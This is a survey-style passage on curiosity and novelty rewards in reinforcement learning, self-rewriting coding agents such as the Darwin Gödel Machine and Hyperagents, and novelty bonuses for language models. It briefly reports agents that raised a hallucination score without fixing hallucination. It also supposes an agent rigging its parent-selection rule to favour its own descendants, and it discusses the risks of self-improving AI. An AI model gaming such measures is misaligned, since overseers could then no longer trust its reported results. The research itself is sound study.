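Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, proposed "detachment" as one explanation for why bonuses fail. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the left one, happens to wander into the right one, and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the left maze still offers plenty of reward, but the agent has used up the reward on the way there. It therefore has no incentive to go back, and it may have forgotten the route. A second problem, "derailment", occurs when an agent tries to return to a distant place but the random actions meant for exploration knock it off course.

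Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has found and how it reached them. It chooses a place from the archive, returns there without exploring, explores from that point, and adds any new places to the archive. If it finds a better route to a known place, it replaces the old route, much as MAP-Elites replaces a design with a better one. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and more than 650,000 when the researchers supplied some knowledge of the game. These versions returned to places by restoring a saved state of the game, which a robot could not do in the real world. A later version learned a policy for returning instead.

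Curiosity bonuses also improved. In 2020, Google DeepMind's Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari benchmark. It combined a long-term bonus from Random Network Distillation with a second bonus for situations that were new within the current playthrough.

### A measure that moves with the learner

The agent calculates all these rewards in some internal representation of what it sees. If the representation changes, the same screen can become more or less novel. For example, if learning doubles every feature value and the forward model's predictions double too, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.2, and the reward, which is the squared error, quadruples.

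In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues sought features that were stable, compact, and sufficient, meaning that they left out nothing important. They rated four kinds:

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Network trained to reconstruct the image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse model | No | Yes | Maybe |

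Burda and colleagues found that curiosity rewards based on predicting raw pixels did badly in every environment. Random features did surprisingly well, partly because they never change, which gives the forward model a fixed target and makes the reward steadier. Inverse-model features did better than random ones in only 55% of the Atari games. But when the researchers moved a trained agent to a Mario level with different colours, only the inverse-model features still helped, so learned features may carry over better to new places.

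*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes another design choice in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which trains its encoder only through the inverse model and gives the agent's policy a separate encoder. The agent therefore measures novelty in a representation it does not use to choose actions. The 2026 system trains one encoder on both the inverse and forward predictions and uses it for the whole world model. It needs the inverse prediction because an encoder trained only to make its own features predictable could give every image the same features. Every prediction would then be correct, leaving no error to use as a curiosity reward.

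A changing representation can also create novelty. Mantiuk and colleagues studied an agent whose reward was based on counting visits to its own internal codes. Its world model kept changing a few parts of these codes, so the agent could find novelty without going anywhere new. Its observations and behavior were less varied than those of agents with other rewards. The codes changed through ordinary learning, without deliberate self-modification.

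*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 intrinsic rewards in a simpler setting. At each step, an agent chose which of several numbers to observe, and a separate learner tried to predict each one. Some numbers stayed constant, some varied randomly around a fixed average, and others drifted. Rewarding the agent for changes in a learner's weights worked well, but only if the learner adjusted its own learning rate, raising it when it could make progress and lowering it when it could not.

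If a random number typically differs from its average by 1, a learner predicting it with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 will keep changing its weight by about 0.1 at every step, so the agent will keep receiving reward for watching noise. If the learner reduces its rate to 0.001, the reward almost disappears. None of the 15 rewards consistently produced useful behaviour when the learners could not adjust their rates.

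### Curiosity about hidden states

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, based a reward directly on an agent's internal state. Their world model has a memory and a "hidden state", a list of numbers that summarises the current situation. Before each observation, the model uses its memory and the last action to form a belief about what the hidden state will be. It then updates this belief using the observation. The reward is the size of the update:

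hidden-state curiosity = KL (belief after the observation ‖ belief before it)

Tinker and colleagues trained a simulated duck to find its way out of mazes. In one maze, the nearby exit always gave a reward of 1. The other exit was farther away, behind an obstacle, and gave 0 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5. The agents received no intrinsic reward, a reward for varied actions, one of two curiosity rewards (hidden-state curiosity or ordinary prediction error), or a combination of varied actions and curiosity. The researchers trained 360 agents of each type in normal mazes and the same number in mazes where some walls near the wrong exit changed colour at random at every step.

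The combinations that included curiosity worked best in normal mazes. The flickering walls made agents with prediction-error curiosity choose the better exit less often, and some circled near the walls. Agents with hidden-state curiosity performed no worse with the flickering walls. In a second experiment, the agents moved through three increasingly large mazes in which the correct exit changed sides. Agents with hidden-state curiosity again withstood the noise, and they quickly stopped using exits that no longer gave a reward.

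The formula alone does not guarantee this result. Suppose a wall shows one of eight colours at random. If the hidden state records the colour, each observation raises the model's probability for the colour shown from one in eight to one, and the reward is 3 bits every time. If it records only that the wall flickers, the reward is zero. Training encourages the second kind of hidden state by penalising large updates, but it also requires the model to predict its observations, so the result depends on the balance between these aims. Tinker and colleagues found their settings by extensive trial and error and recommend further study of how the settings affect the response to noise.

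### Empowerment

Novelty, surprise and information gain all concern what an agent has seen or learned. Empowerment measures how much control it has over what happens next. Belikov gives the standard definition:

empowerment of a state = the largest possible value of [H(next state) − H(next state, given the action)]

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the available actions. The first term is high if the agent can reach many different states, and the second is low if each action has a predictable result. An agent that can reliably move in four directions from the middle of a grid has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a corner, where it can only move in two directions or stay put, it has three possible results and an empowerment of about 1.6 bits. On ice so slippery that its actions make no difference to where it ends up, its empowerment is zero.

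An agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to watch static it cannot control, but it may get stuck in another way. In Belikov's example, flipping a switch with many settings gives the agent many predictable results, so it may do nothing else. The agent's own records can have the same effect. An agent with a notebook can write random letters and later read back exactly what it wrote. Ten letters from an alphabet of 26 would give it about 47 bits of control, even though the text was meaningless. An agent that could write to its own memory would presumably have the same opportunity.

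Belikov doubts that a better reward formula can solve this problem and suggests limiting the agent's resources instead. If every action uses energy and an agent low on energy loses control of its movements, it has to leave the switch and recharge.

### Three drives side by side

Mantiuk and colleagues compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in small grid worlds with walls, slippery ice and lava that killed the agent. Their first agent had a fixed representation of its position and direction, and each version ran for 10,000 steps. With information gain, the agent discovered the most states but often died, because it kept testing the ice and slipping into the lava. With empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards gave the best balance, with the agent exploring most of the world and avoiding areas it could not control once it had recognised them.

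The second agent learned its own representation from images. The researchers trained it with only intrinsic reward in worlds that were either predictable or partly random, then tested how well it pursued external rewards in new layouts.

| Reward | Typical behaviour during training | Where the training helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Moved among a limited set of states | Predictable worlds |
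| Information gain | Explored widely, but watched randomly moving objects in random worlds | Predictable worlds |
| Empowerment | Stayed in open areas of predictable worlds and kept moving in random ones | Random worlds |

No single drive was best everywhere, but combining information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as either alone. The advantage of combining them was smaller than for the first agent.

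The information-gain reward for the second agent had the same form as hidden-state curiosity, but noise distracted this agent. This is probably because the flickering colours in Tinker's mazes did not affect the agent's movements, so its hidden state could leave them out, whereas randomly moving walls could block the agent's path, so a useful representation had to include them. Each time the walls moved, the agent's beliefs changed again. Both rewards measure information about the present state of the world, which may never run out, just as each throw of a die gives new information.

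## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and keep novel variants, 2023–2026

The curious agents of deep reinforcement learning change their weights but not their code. Eurisko's edits to its own code mostly caused bugs, and the success-story system began with random instructions. Language models have learned from a great deal of human-written code, so they can often turn a description of a change into code that runs. In their survey, Ren and colleagues say language models made self-modification practical by greatly reducing the number of changes a search has to consider.

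Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program, the improver, which asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by the quality of the programs it produced for practice tasks. The main task was to find a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits. With GPT-4, results improved over the first few rounds of self-editing, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral they got worse. An improver developed on this task also beat the original on five others, including a set of logic problems, where it raised the score from 21% to 75%. Only the prompt encouraged novelty. It told the model that its main improvement "must be novel and non-trivial", and Zelikman and colleagues chose the starting program that seemed to draw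 the most novel proposals from GPT-4.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests and added an archive of earlier agents, as in quality-diversity search.

The archive starts with one simple agent. It consists of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

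1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Show another model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and its log from a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. Have the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. The most promising agents get a longer test.
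5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has:

weight = [1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))] × [1 ÷ (1 + number of children)]

The score is the fraction of tasks solved, and an agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

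| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A writes the best code, but the system is more likely to branch from B because it has not yet done so. Agent C still has a small chance of being chosen despite its low score.

Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a "novelty bonus". It works like a visit count applied to agents instead of places. It does not compare the agents' code or behaviour, so a child almost identical to its parent still starts with the full bonus. The paper describes Darwinian search as keeping a variant if it is "interestingly new", but any child that still works enters the archive.

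After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might make, such as enabling the agent to view part of a file, replace a single passage, or make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

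Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-editing: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the agent with the highest score | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance most, because every later agent then inherited the effects of a bad edit. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both, which suggests how an archive helps, although small dips on 60 tasks may be due to chance. Always branching from the best agent lowered the SWE-bench score by about ten points. That version removed both the novelty bonus and the randomness, so the comparison does not show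 how much the bonus contributed.

Self-editing also seems to have made the agents better at editing themselves. In the full system, 51% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. But the SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000, so the full system had more than twice the budget. The Polyglot result has stronger support, with three runs averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

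The improvements partly carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained only about one point on that benchmark when Zhang and colleagues switched it to either of two Claude models. In a separate trial aimed at reducing hallucination, some agents raised the measured score without fixing the hallucination.

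### Judging an agent by its descendants

A good programmer can still produce poor successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, therefore chooses parents by how well their whole families perform. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, give the formula for this measure, clade metaproductivity:

clade metaproductivity = tasks solved by an agent and all its descendants ÷ tasks they attempted

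Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 80, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 48 of 80. A scores higher on its own, 60% to 40%, but B scores higher when the descendants' results are included, 56% to 32%. The Huxley machine would therefore usually branch from B.

The machine uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each family from the range its results make plausible, and branches from the agent with the highest draw. A family with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes beats a family with a higher rate. This uncertainty leads the machine to explore without a bonus for agents with few children.

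*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true clade metaproductivity of every agent could imitate the original Gödel machine. A real program has only estimates from a limited number of tests, so the theorem is a reason to choose this measure but does not guarantee good rewrites.

### Letting the agent edit the search

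In the Darwin machine, people wrote the step that turns a failed task into a request for a change, and designed it specifically for programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable. A hyperagent is a single program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The ability to edit this step matters most outside programming, where getting better at the task does not make an agent better at editing code.

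One such task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Over five runs, the median accuracy of the best agents rose from 0% to 71%. It stayed at 0% in runs without an archive and in runs where the meta agent could not change. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

The meta agents also learned skills that carried over to a new task. Without being told to, they wrote themselves a memory and a tool for tracking which changes had worked. Zhang and colleagues paired them with the original task agent and had them adapt it to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, they produced graders with a median accuracy of about 62%, while the original meta agent's median was still zero.

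In the main experiments the meta agent could not change how the system chose parents. A smaller experiment allowed this. The system started by choosing parents at random, and the newest agent's code then decided which agents would be parents next. Zhang and colleagues compared this with purely random choice and with a hand-written rule similar to the Darwin machine's. The scores are averages over paper review and a robotics task:

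| How the system chose parents | Test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| By a rule the agents could edit | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| By the hand-written rule | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The editable rule did not beat the hand-written one. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the editable rule beat random choice either.

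The rules the agents wrote are more informative than the scores. In all five runs, the agents soon added a bonus of this form to each agent's score:

exploration bonus = c × √[ln(all children + 1) ÷ (this agent's children + 1)]

The number c sets how much the bonus counts. If the archive's agents have 20 children in total and c is 1, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 1.74 and one with nine children gets 0.55. Some later versions added bonuses for diversity or for recent agents, and several runs raised c by 40% when scores had become nearly equal and progress seemed to have stalled. The agents wrote this novelty bonus themselves but probably did not invent it, because the formula is a standard one from 2002 and was very likely in the language model's training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents' rules did worse than the hand-written one because they were more complicated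 and more sensitive to their settings.

*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) keeps the hand-written rule but adds a model that predicts each edit's effect before the system tests it. A surprise or learning-progress reward for self-modification would need such predictions, but this system uses them to revise proposed edits. It still favours parents with high scores and few children.

### Tests that change with the agents

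A fixed test limits how far such a search can go. In a plain-language account of their work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues compare the agent to a student who studies only for one exam and stops after acing it. In their long runs with a fixed test, the best candidates eventually looked about equally good, and the search stalled.

Iacob and colleagues named their Red Queen Gödel Machine after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The system keeps agents that do tasks and agents that judge the results in the same archive, and it improves both. Each run consists of periods in which a single judge scores all the work, so that scores within a period remain comparable. Meanwhile, the system tests rival judges on examples already labelled by people. At the end of the period, the best judge takes over, and the system erases every score that depended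 on the old judge. When the researchers kept the old scores in a control run, a new judge hardly changed the ranking of the agents.

The system compares judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values given their results. This makes a judge less likely to replace another through luck. A judge that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets an estimate of about 64%, so it does not replace a current judge that is right on 80 of 100, whose estimate is about 73%.

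In the programming experiments, the judge was a code reviewer that supplemented the usual tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of the tasks not used in the search on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. A system combining hyperagents with the Huxley machine's search solved 75.0%. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. With a standard scaffold, the same model at that setting solved 68.8%.

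The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best Red Queen agent's papers and 21.8% of the papers by the agent from the fixed-judge search. But the Red Queen search had produced one of the four reviewers, and no people judged the papers. The strictest reviewer, an existing one from the company Sakana AI, accepted only 5% of the Red Queen agent's papers and 1% of the other agent's. In proof writing, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a system designed by hand, but the advantage disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left their own grader out of the panel.

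Changing the judge can create pressure to do something new. After replacing a reviewer, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A writer could then no longer rely on whatever had persuaded the old reviewer. This resembles the betting game of 1997, in which a trick stopped earning rewards once the opponent had learned it. But the Red Queen system rewards a paper for being accepted, not for being different, so an old approach can still earn rewards if it satisfies the new reviewer. The human-labelled examples also limit the system, since a judge cannot show improvement on qualities that the labels do not capture. Iacob and colleagues keep these examples because without them the judges and the agents could drift together toward a worthless standard.

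### Improvement without scores

In the most direct challenge to this line of work, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues examined whether an agent could improve without test scores to guide it. Their system, ELITE, prompts the current agent for several different improvements and builds each one separately from the same starting code. A language model then reads the resulting programs, looks for ideas that work together or conflict, and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones. The system checks that this agent runs properly but never tries it on a programming task during the search.

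On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and the Huxley machine reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. The three scores are close, since one task is worth 1.7 points.

This makes the archive look less essential. ELITE keeps one agent at a time and replaces it with the next one that works, much like the version of the Darwin machine that did badly without an archive. But ELITE tries several ideas in each generation before deciding what to keep, so it gets variety without storing old agents. It also started from a much stronger agent, which may make bad edits rarer. The comparison does not show how much each difference matters. When Ren and colleagues stopped checking whether each program runs, performance collapsed, so the system still depends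 on some outside test.

Other recent systems keep the scores but change how the search uses them. According to Ren and colleagues, the *Mendel Gödel Machine*, from August 2026, shares information between lines of descent, while Group-Evolving Agents selects whole groups and measures novelty by tasks. Group-Evolving Agents is closer to novelty search than the Darwin machine is, because it considers something about the agents besides how many children they have. *Mendel Gödel Machine* cites biological work on how one set of genes can produce different bodies, but its search still relies on task results.

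### Whose novelty is it?

None of these systems rewrites everything that determines its behaviour. The table shows what each can change while it runs.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | The language model and the scoring |
| Darwin machine | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The model, the diagnosis step, the choice of parents and the tests |
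| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the part that proposes changes | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Red Queen machine | The agents' code and, between periods, the judge | The model, the human-labelled examples and the rules for replacing a judge |
| ELITE | The agent's code | The model and the check that a program runs |

Zhang and colleagues expect that agents like the Darwin machine's could one day rewrite the scripts that train their models, but they left this out because of the cost. Unlike most such systems, Dream-RSI, described in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves the exploration policy by replaying records of past discoveries.

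The Darwin machine's bonus is a rule of the outer search, not a drive of the agent. The search picks an agent more often if it has few children, but the agent never receives the bonus, and no training adjusts its model to earn more of it. The agent is instructed to become a better programmer and has no way of seeking the bonus. By contrast, an agent trained on a curiosity reward changes its behaviour to get more of that reward.

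The hyperagents that wrote their own bonus come closer to having a drive, because the bonus rule was part of their code and they could strengthen it. But they wrote it to find agents with higher task scores, and the system kept measuring them by those scores, so their exploration still served an outside goal.

An agent that can edit the rule for selecting parents could also cheat by favouring its own descendants whatever their scores, much as Eurisko's heuristic H59 assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Zhang and colleagues do not report that this happened. They kept the tests out of the agents' reach in every experiment, partly for safety, as Lenat protected part of Eurisko.

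### Clune's case and a different proposal

Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, worked on both the Darwin machine and hyperagents and later co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence. His essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* gives three reasons. First, superintelligent AI could cure diseases, end poverty and spare ecosystems, and he expects these benefits to outweigh the harm. Second, he believes that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should be among them. Third, he argues that open-ended search can make AI safer by finding a model's surprising abilities and failures before someone else does.

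The last reason has the most evidence behind it, but it does not by itself justify work on systems that rewrite themselves. One of Clune's examples, Rainbow Teaming, makes good use of an archive to search for many different prompts that make a model misbehave, but the method does not have to rewrite itself. A researcher could accept this argument and work only on such tools.

The argument from inevitability holds if one more careful company would not change when self-improving AI arrives, because then the company can only help. But the essay does not address the possibility that the company makes it arrive sooner, which would give everyone less time to solve the safety problems that Clune takes seriously.

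Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, reject the aim of AI that improves itself without people, though they were not replying to Clune's essay. They object because such a system might pursue a badly specified goal, for example by "solving AI" in a way that ignores human needs. They propose building AI that is good at research with people, from choosing problems to checking results, so that people can redirect the work at each step. They also expect this to be faster, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things.

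Weston and Foerster expect successful collaboration to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so they disagree with Clune mainly about how to get there. Foerster is also one of the researchers behind hyperagents. Weston and Foerster's claim about speed is a prediction, and it weakens as AI systems overtake people in more parts of research, which they expect to happen. Their claim about safety is independent of speed but requires people to understand the work well enough to correct it. The *Hyperagents* paper warns that self-improving systems may eventually change faster than people can check them.

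### What laboratories reported in late 2026

Weston and Foerster, who both work at Meta, wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies were clearly aiming for self-improving systems while knowing the long-term risks. In the November 2026 version of Meta's hyperagents paper, however, Zhang and colleagues write that they have not yet shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and tests stayed the same. The agents built better successors by improving the code around a frozen model, but they did not help train a better model.

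The Red Queen team, which includes researchers at NVIDIA, reported using GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model to help with experiments and check proofs while developing its method for improving AI agents.

Zhang and colleagues credit their gains to the archive and the editable meta agent, and Iacob and colleagues credit theirs to judges that improve along with the agents they score. Neither team credits its gains to rewarding agents for novelty.

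## Novelty rewards for language models, 2025–2026

The coding agents in the last section rewrite the program around a language model without changing its weights. Other researchers have rewarded language models directly for novelty, either during training or while the model writes an answer.

Most novelty rewards for language models build on a common way of training a model to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, say 16, and a program checks which are right. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular version, compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the better answers more probable. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Training also tends to narrow the range of approaches the model tries. A useful measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right.

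Curiosity rewards were designed for agents that see images or sensor readings. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, raises the question of what should count as novelty for a language model. Researchers have looked for novelty in the model's output, its activations and gradients, the tasks it sets itself, and its predictions about the world.

### Surprise at its own output

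In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting similar answers. They summarised each answer as a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells, and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers ended up in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

They then turned to the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The bonus for an answer is

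curiosity bonus = average over its tokens of −log (probability the model gave to the token)

This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the formula for surprise, applied to the model's own writing. Dai and colleagues limit the bonus so that it cannot outweigh the task:

total reward = task reward + ω × the smaller of (|task reward| ÷ κ) and (α × curiosity bonus)

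Here κ sets the limit, α scales the bonus, and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 2, and α and ω are both 1. The total rewards are then:

| | Confident answer (each token had probability 0.9) | Unusual answer (each token had probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.50 |

With this bonus, the model gets the largest reward for unusual correct answers and the largest penalty for confident wrong ones. Dai and colleagues prove that training with it shifts the model's probabilities accordingly.

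They designed another bonus for training methods that use a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. They trained up to 16 critics on different samples of the data and rewarded the model for answers on which the critics' estimates differed. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the spread in these estimates approximates a bonus based on visit counts.

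On four sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2% after ordinary GRPO training and 50.6% with the perplexity bonus. On the 2024 AIME, a hard 30-problem competition, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, or about two more problems. Using sixteen critics raised the average of a different training method from 46.5% to 48.6%, while using two made almost no difference.

The perplexity bonus helped only if it was temporary. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full strength throughout training, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept it strong at first and then removed it abruptly. The bonus also helped the model stay more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that gradually disappeared under ordinary training.

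A model rewarded in this way can create its own noisy-television problem. Its average surprise at its own output measures how randomly it writes, so it can earn more reward by writing more randomly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that a model can raise its novelty score with incoherent text. The limit on the bonus and its removal late in training both restrain this.

*ExTra* (2026) gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers, so the model isn't rewarded for new kinds of mistakes. It measures novelty by comparing the meaning of each answer with that of other answers to the same problem. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims to make a model's replies more varied. It adds a small network that tries to predict the context created by the model's next token, and rewards the model when that prediction fails. Some intrinsic rewards don't favour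 novelty. The survey also lists INTUITOR, which uses a model's certainty about its own answers as the only reward.

### Novelty in hidden activations

Two answers can use different words for the same reasoning. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, therefore measured novelty in the model's hidden activations. Their method, RepExp, can choose which of a model's answers are worth checking:

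1. The model writes a large pool of answers to one question.
2. For each answer, the program averages the activations of the model's last layer over all the tokens and compresses the result into a list of 512 numbers, h.
3. It picks one answer at random, then repeatedly adds the answer that is most novel compared with those it has already picked.
4. It sends only the chosen answers to the checker.

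If h₁ to hₙ belong to the answers it has already picked,

novelty of h = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₙhₙᵀ

The matrix Σ records how strongly the earlier lists point in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose each list has only two numbers, λ is 1, and the program has already picked three answers, all with the list (1, 0). A fourth answer with that list has a novelty of 1/4, while an answer with the list (0, 1) has a novelty of 1, and one with the list (0.6, 0.8) has a novelty of 0.73. After N identical answers, another copy scores 1 ÷ (N + 1). The formula therefore works like a visit count, but it also handles answers that are only partly alike.

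Tuyls and colleagues compared this with picking answers at random. For a model with 14 billion weights, RepExp improved the number of checks needed to find a right answer by about 50% or more on four of five task sets, three in mathematics and one in programming. It helped most on the hardest questions. In a trial with protein sequences, it needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible protein, compared with 240.3 for random picking. These checks used a program that predicts protein structure, not a laboratory test. RepExp reduces the number of checks but not the computing needed to produce the answers, because the model still has to write the whole pool.

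The method depends on how well the model represents its own answers. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed when Tuyls and colleagues made the model write more randomly, probably because incoherent answers also produced unfamiliar activations. Measuring novelty from activations therefore does not by itself prevent nonsense from being rewarded.

They also used the formula as a reward during training, adding β × novelty to each answer's usual reward, which is zero for a wrong answer. The comparison covers only the current group of answers, so the model can get the bonus again later for an approach it has already used. Ordinary GRPO improved a 7-billion-weight model's results with a few attempts per problem, but with many attempts the model did worse than before this training. Training with RepExp removed that loss but slightly lowered accuracy with few attempts.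 On the 2024 AIME, the RepExp model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256.

This bears on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do. The original model assigned higher probability to the GRPO-trained model's answers than to its own, and lower probability to the RepExp-trained model's answers. The RepExp model also solved more problems when given many attempts, so its unusual answers were not just noise. This is reasonable evidence of new behaviour, though only on problems whose answers a program can check.

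### Predicting the model's own computation

*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from Random Network Distillation while a language model is generating text. It adds a small network, the distiller, that predicts the activations of the model's last layer from those of its first. The distiller starts untrained and learns with every token. Its errors become small for computations similar to recent ones and stay large for unfamiliar ones.

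The method, Exploratory Sampling, turns the distiller's prediction into probabilities for the next token and combines them with the model's own:

new probability ∝ (model's probability)^(1 + β) ÷ (distiller's probability)^β

If the model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, while the distiller predicted 80% and 20%, the usual β of 0.25 changes the model's probabilities to 54% and 46%. The method shifts probability towards the token that the distiller underestimated. When a model writes several answers at once, they share one distiller, so an approach that appears in one answer becomes predictable and therefore less likely in the others.

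The gains vary widely. With 16 attempts at each problem of the 2025 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 31.7% with the method and 30.3% without it. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B did about as well with 8 attempts using the method as it did with 64 using rival methods. The method slowed text generation by less than 5%. Too much novelty was harmful. With β at 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model's score after 64 attempts fell from 46.7% to 30.0%.

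Exploratory Sampling comes closest of these methods to finding novelty in a system's own computations, because it trains a separate network, the distiller, to predict them. It makes no lasting change to the system, since the language model's weights stay fixed and the distiller starts again from random weights.

### Novelty in the direction of learning

In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how differently each answer would change the model. An answer's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. Computing full gradients for every answer would take a lot of compute, so their method, G2RL, instead uses the gradient at the model's last layer, averaged over the answer's tokens.

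For each pair of answers to the same problem, G2RL calculates the cosine S between their gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Then

novelty of an answer = √(1 − weighted average of S² over the other answers)

where better answers have more weight. If the other two answers in a group have equal weights and cosines of 0.9 and 0.8, the novelty is 0.52. If the cosines are 0.1 and 0, it is nearly 1.

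G2RL increases the reward for a right answer that would push the weights in a new direction, and the penalty for a wrong answer that would do so. It penalizes other wrong answers less, on the theory that a wrong answer close to the right ones is probably a near miss. Curiosity-Driven Exploration instead penalizes unusual mistakes less. Both methods improved their models, so it remains unclear which treatment of mistakes is better.

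On the 2025 AIME, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with G2RL solved 20.1% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 17.5% for the best competing method and 10.0% for ordinary GRPO. Its gradients were also much more varied, with about 28% of pairs of answers pushing the weights in opposing directions, compared with 6% under GRPO. But its answers were slightly more similar in meaning than GRPO's, according to an external measure. Answers that look similar to a reader can therefore have different effects on a model's training, and a reward for variety in wording or meaning would not capture that difference.

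The scores also show why one should not compare such methods across papers. Dai and colleagues started from the same model as G2RL and reached about 21% on the same competition with ordinary GRPO, slightly more than its best result. They trained on a different set of problems, which apparently mattered more than the novelty reward.

### Tasks a model sets itself

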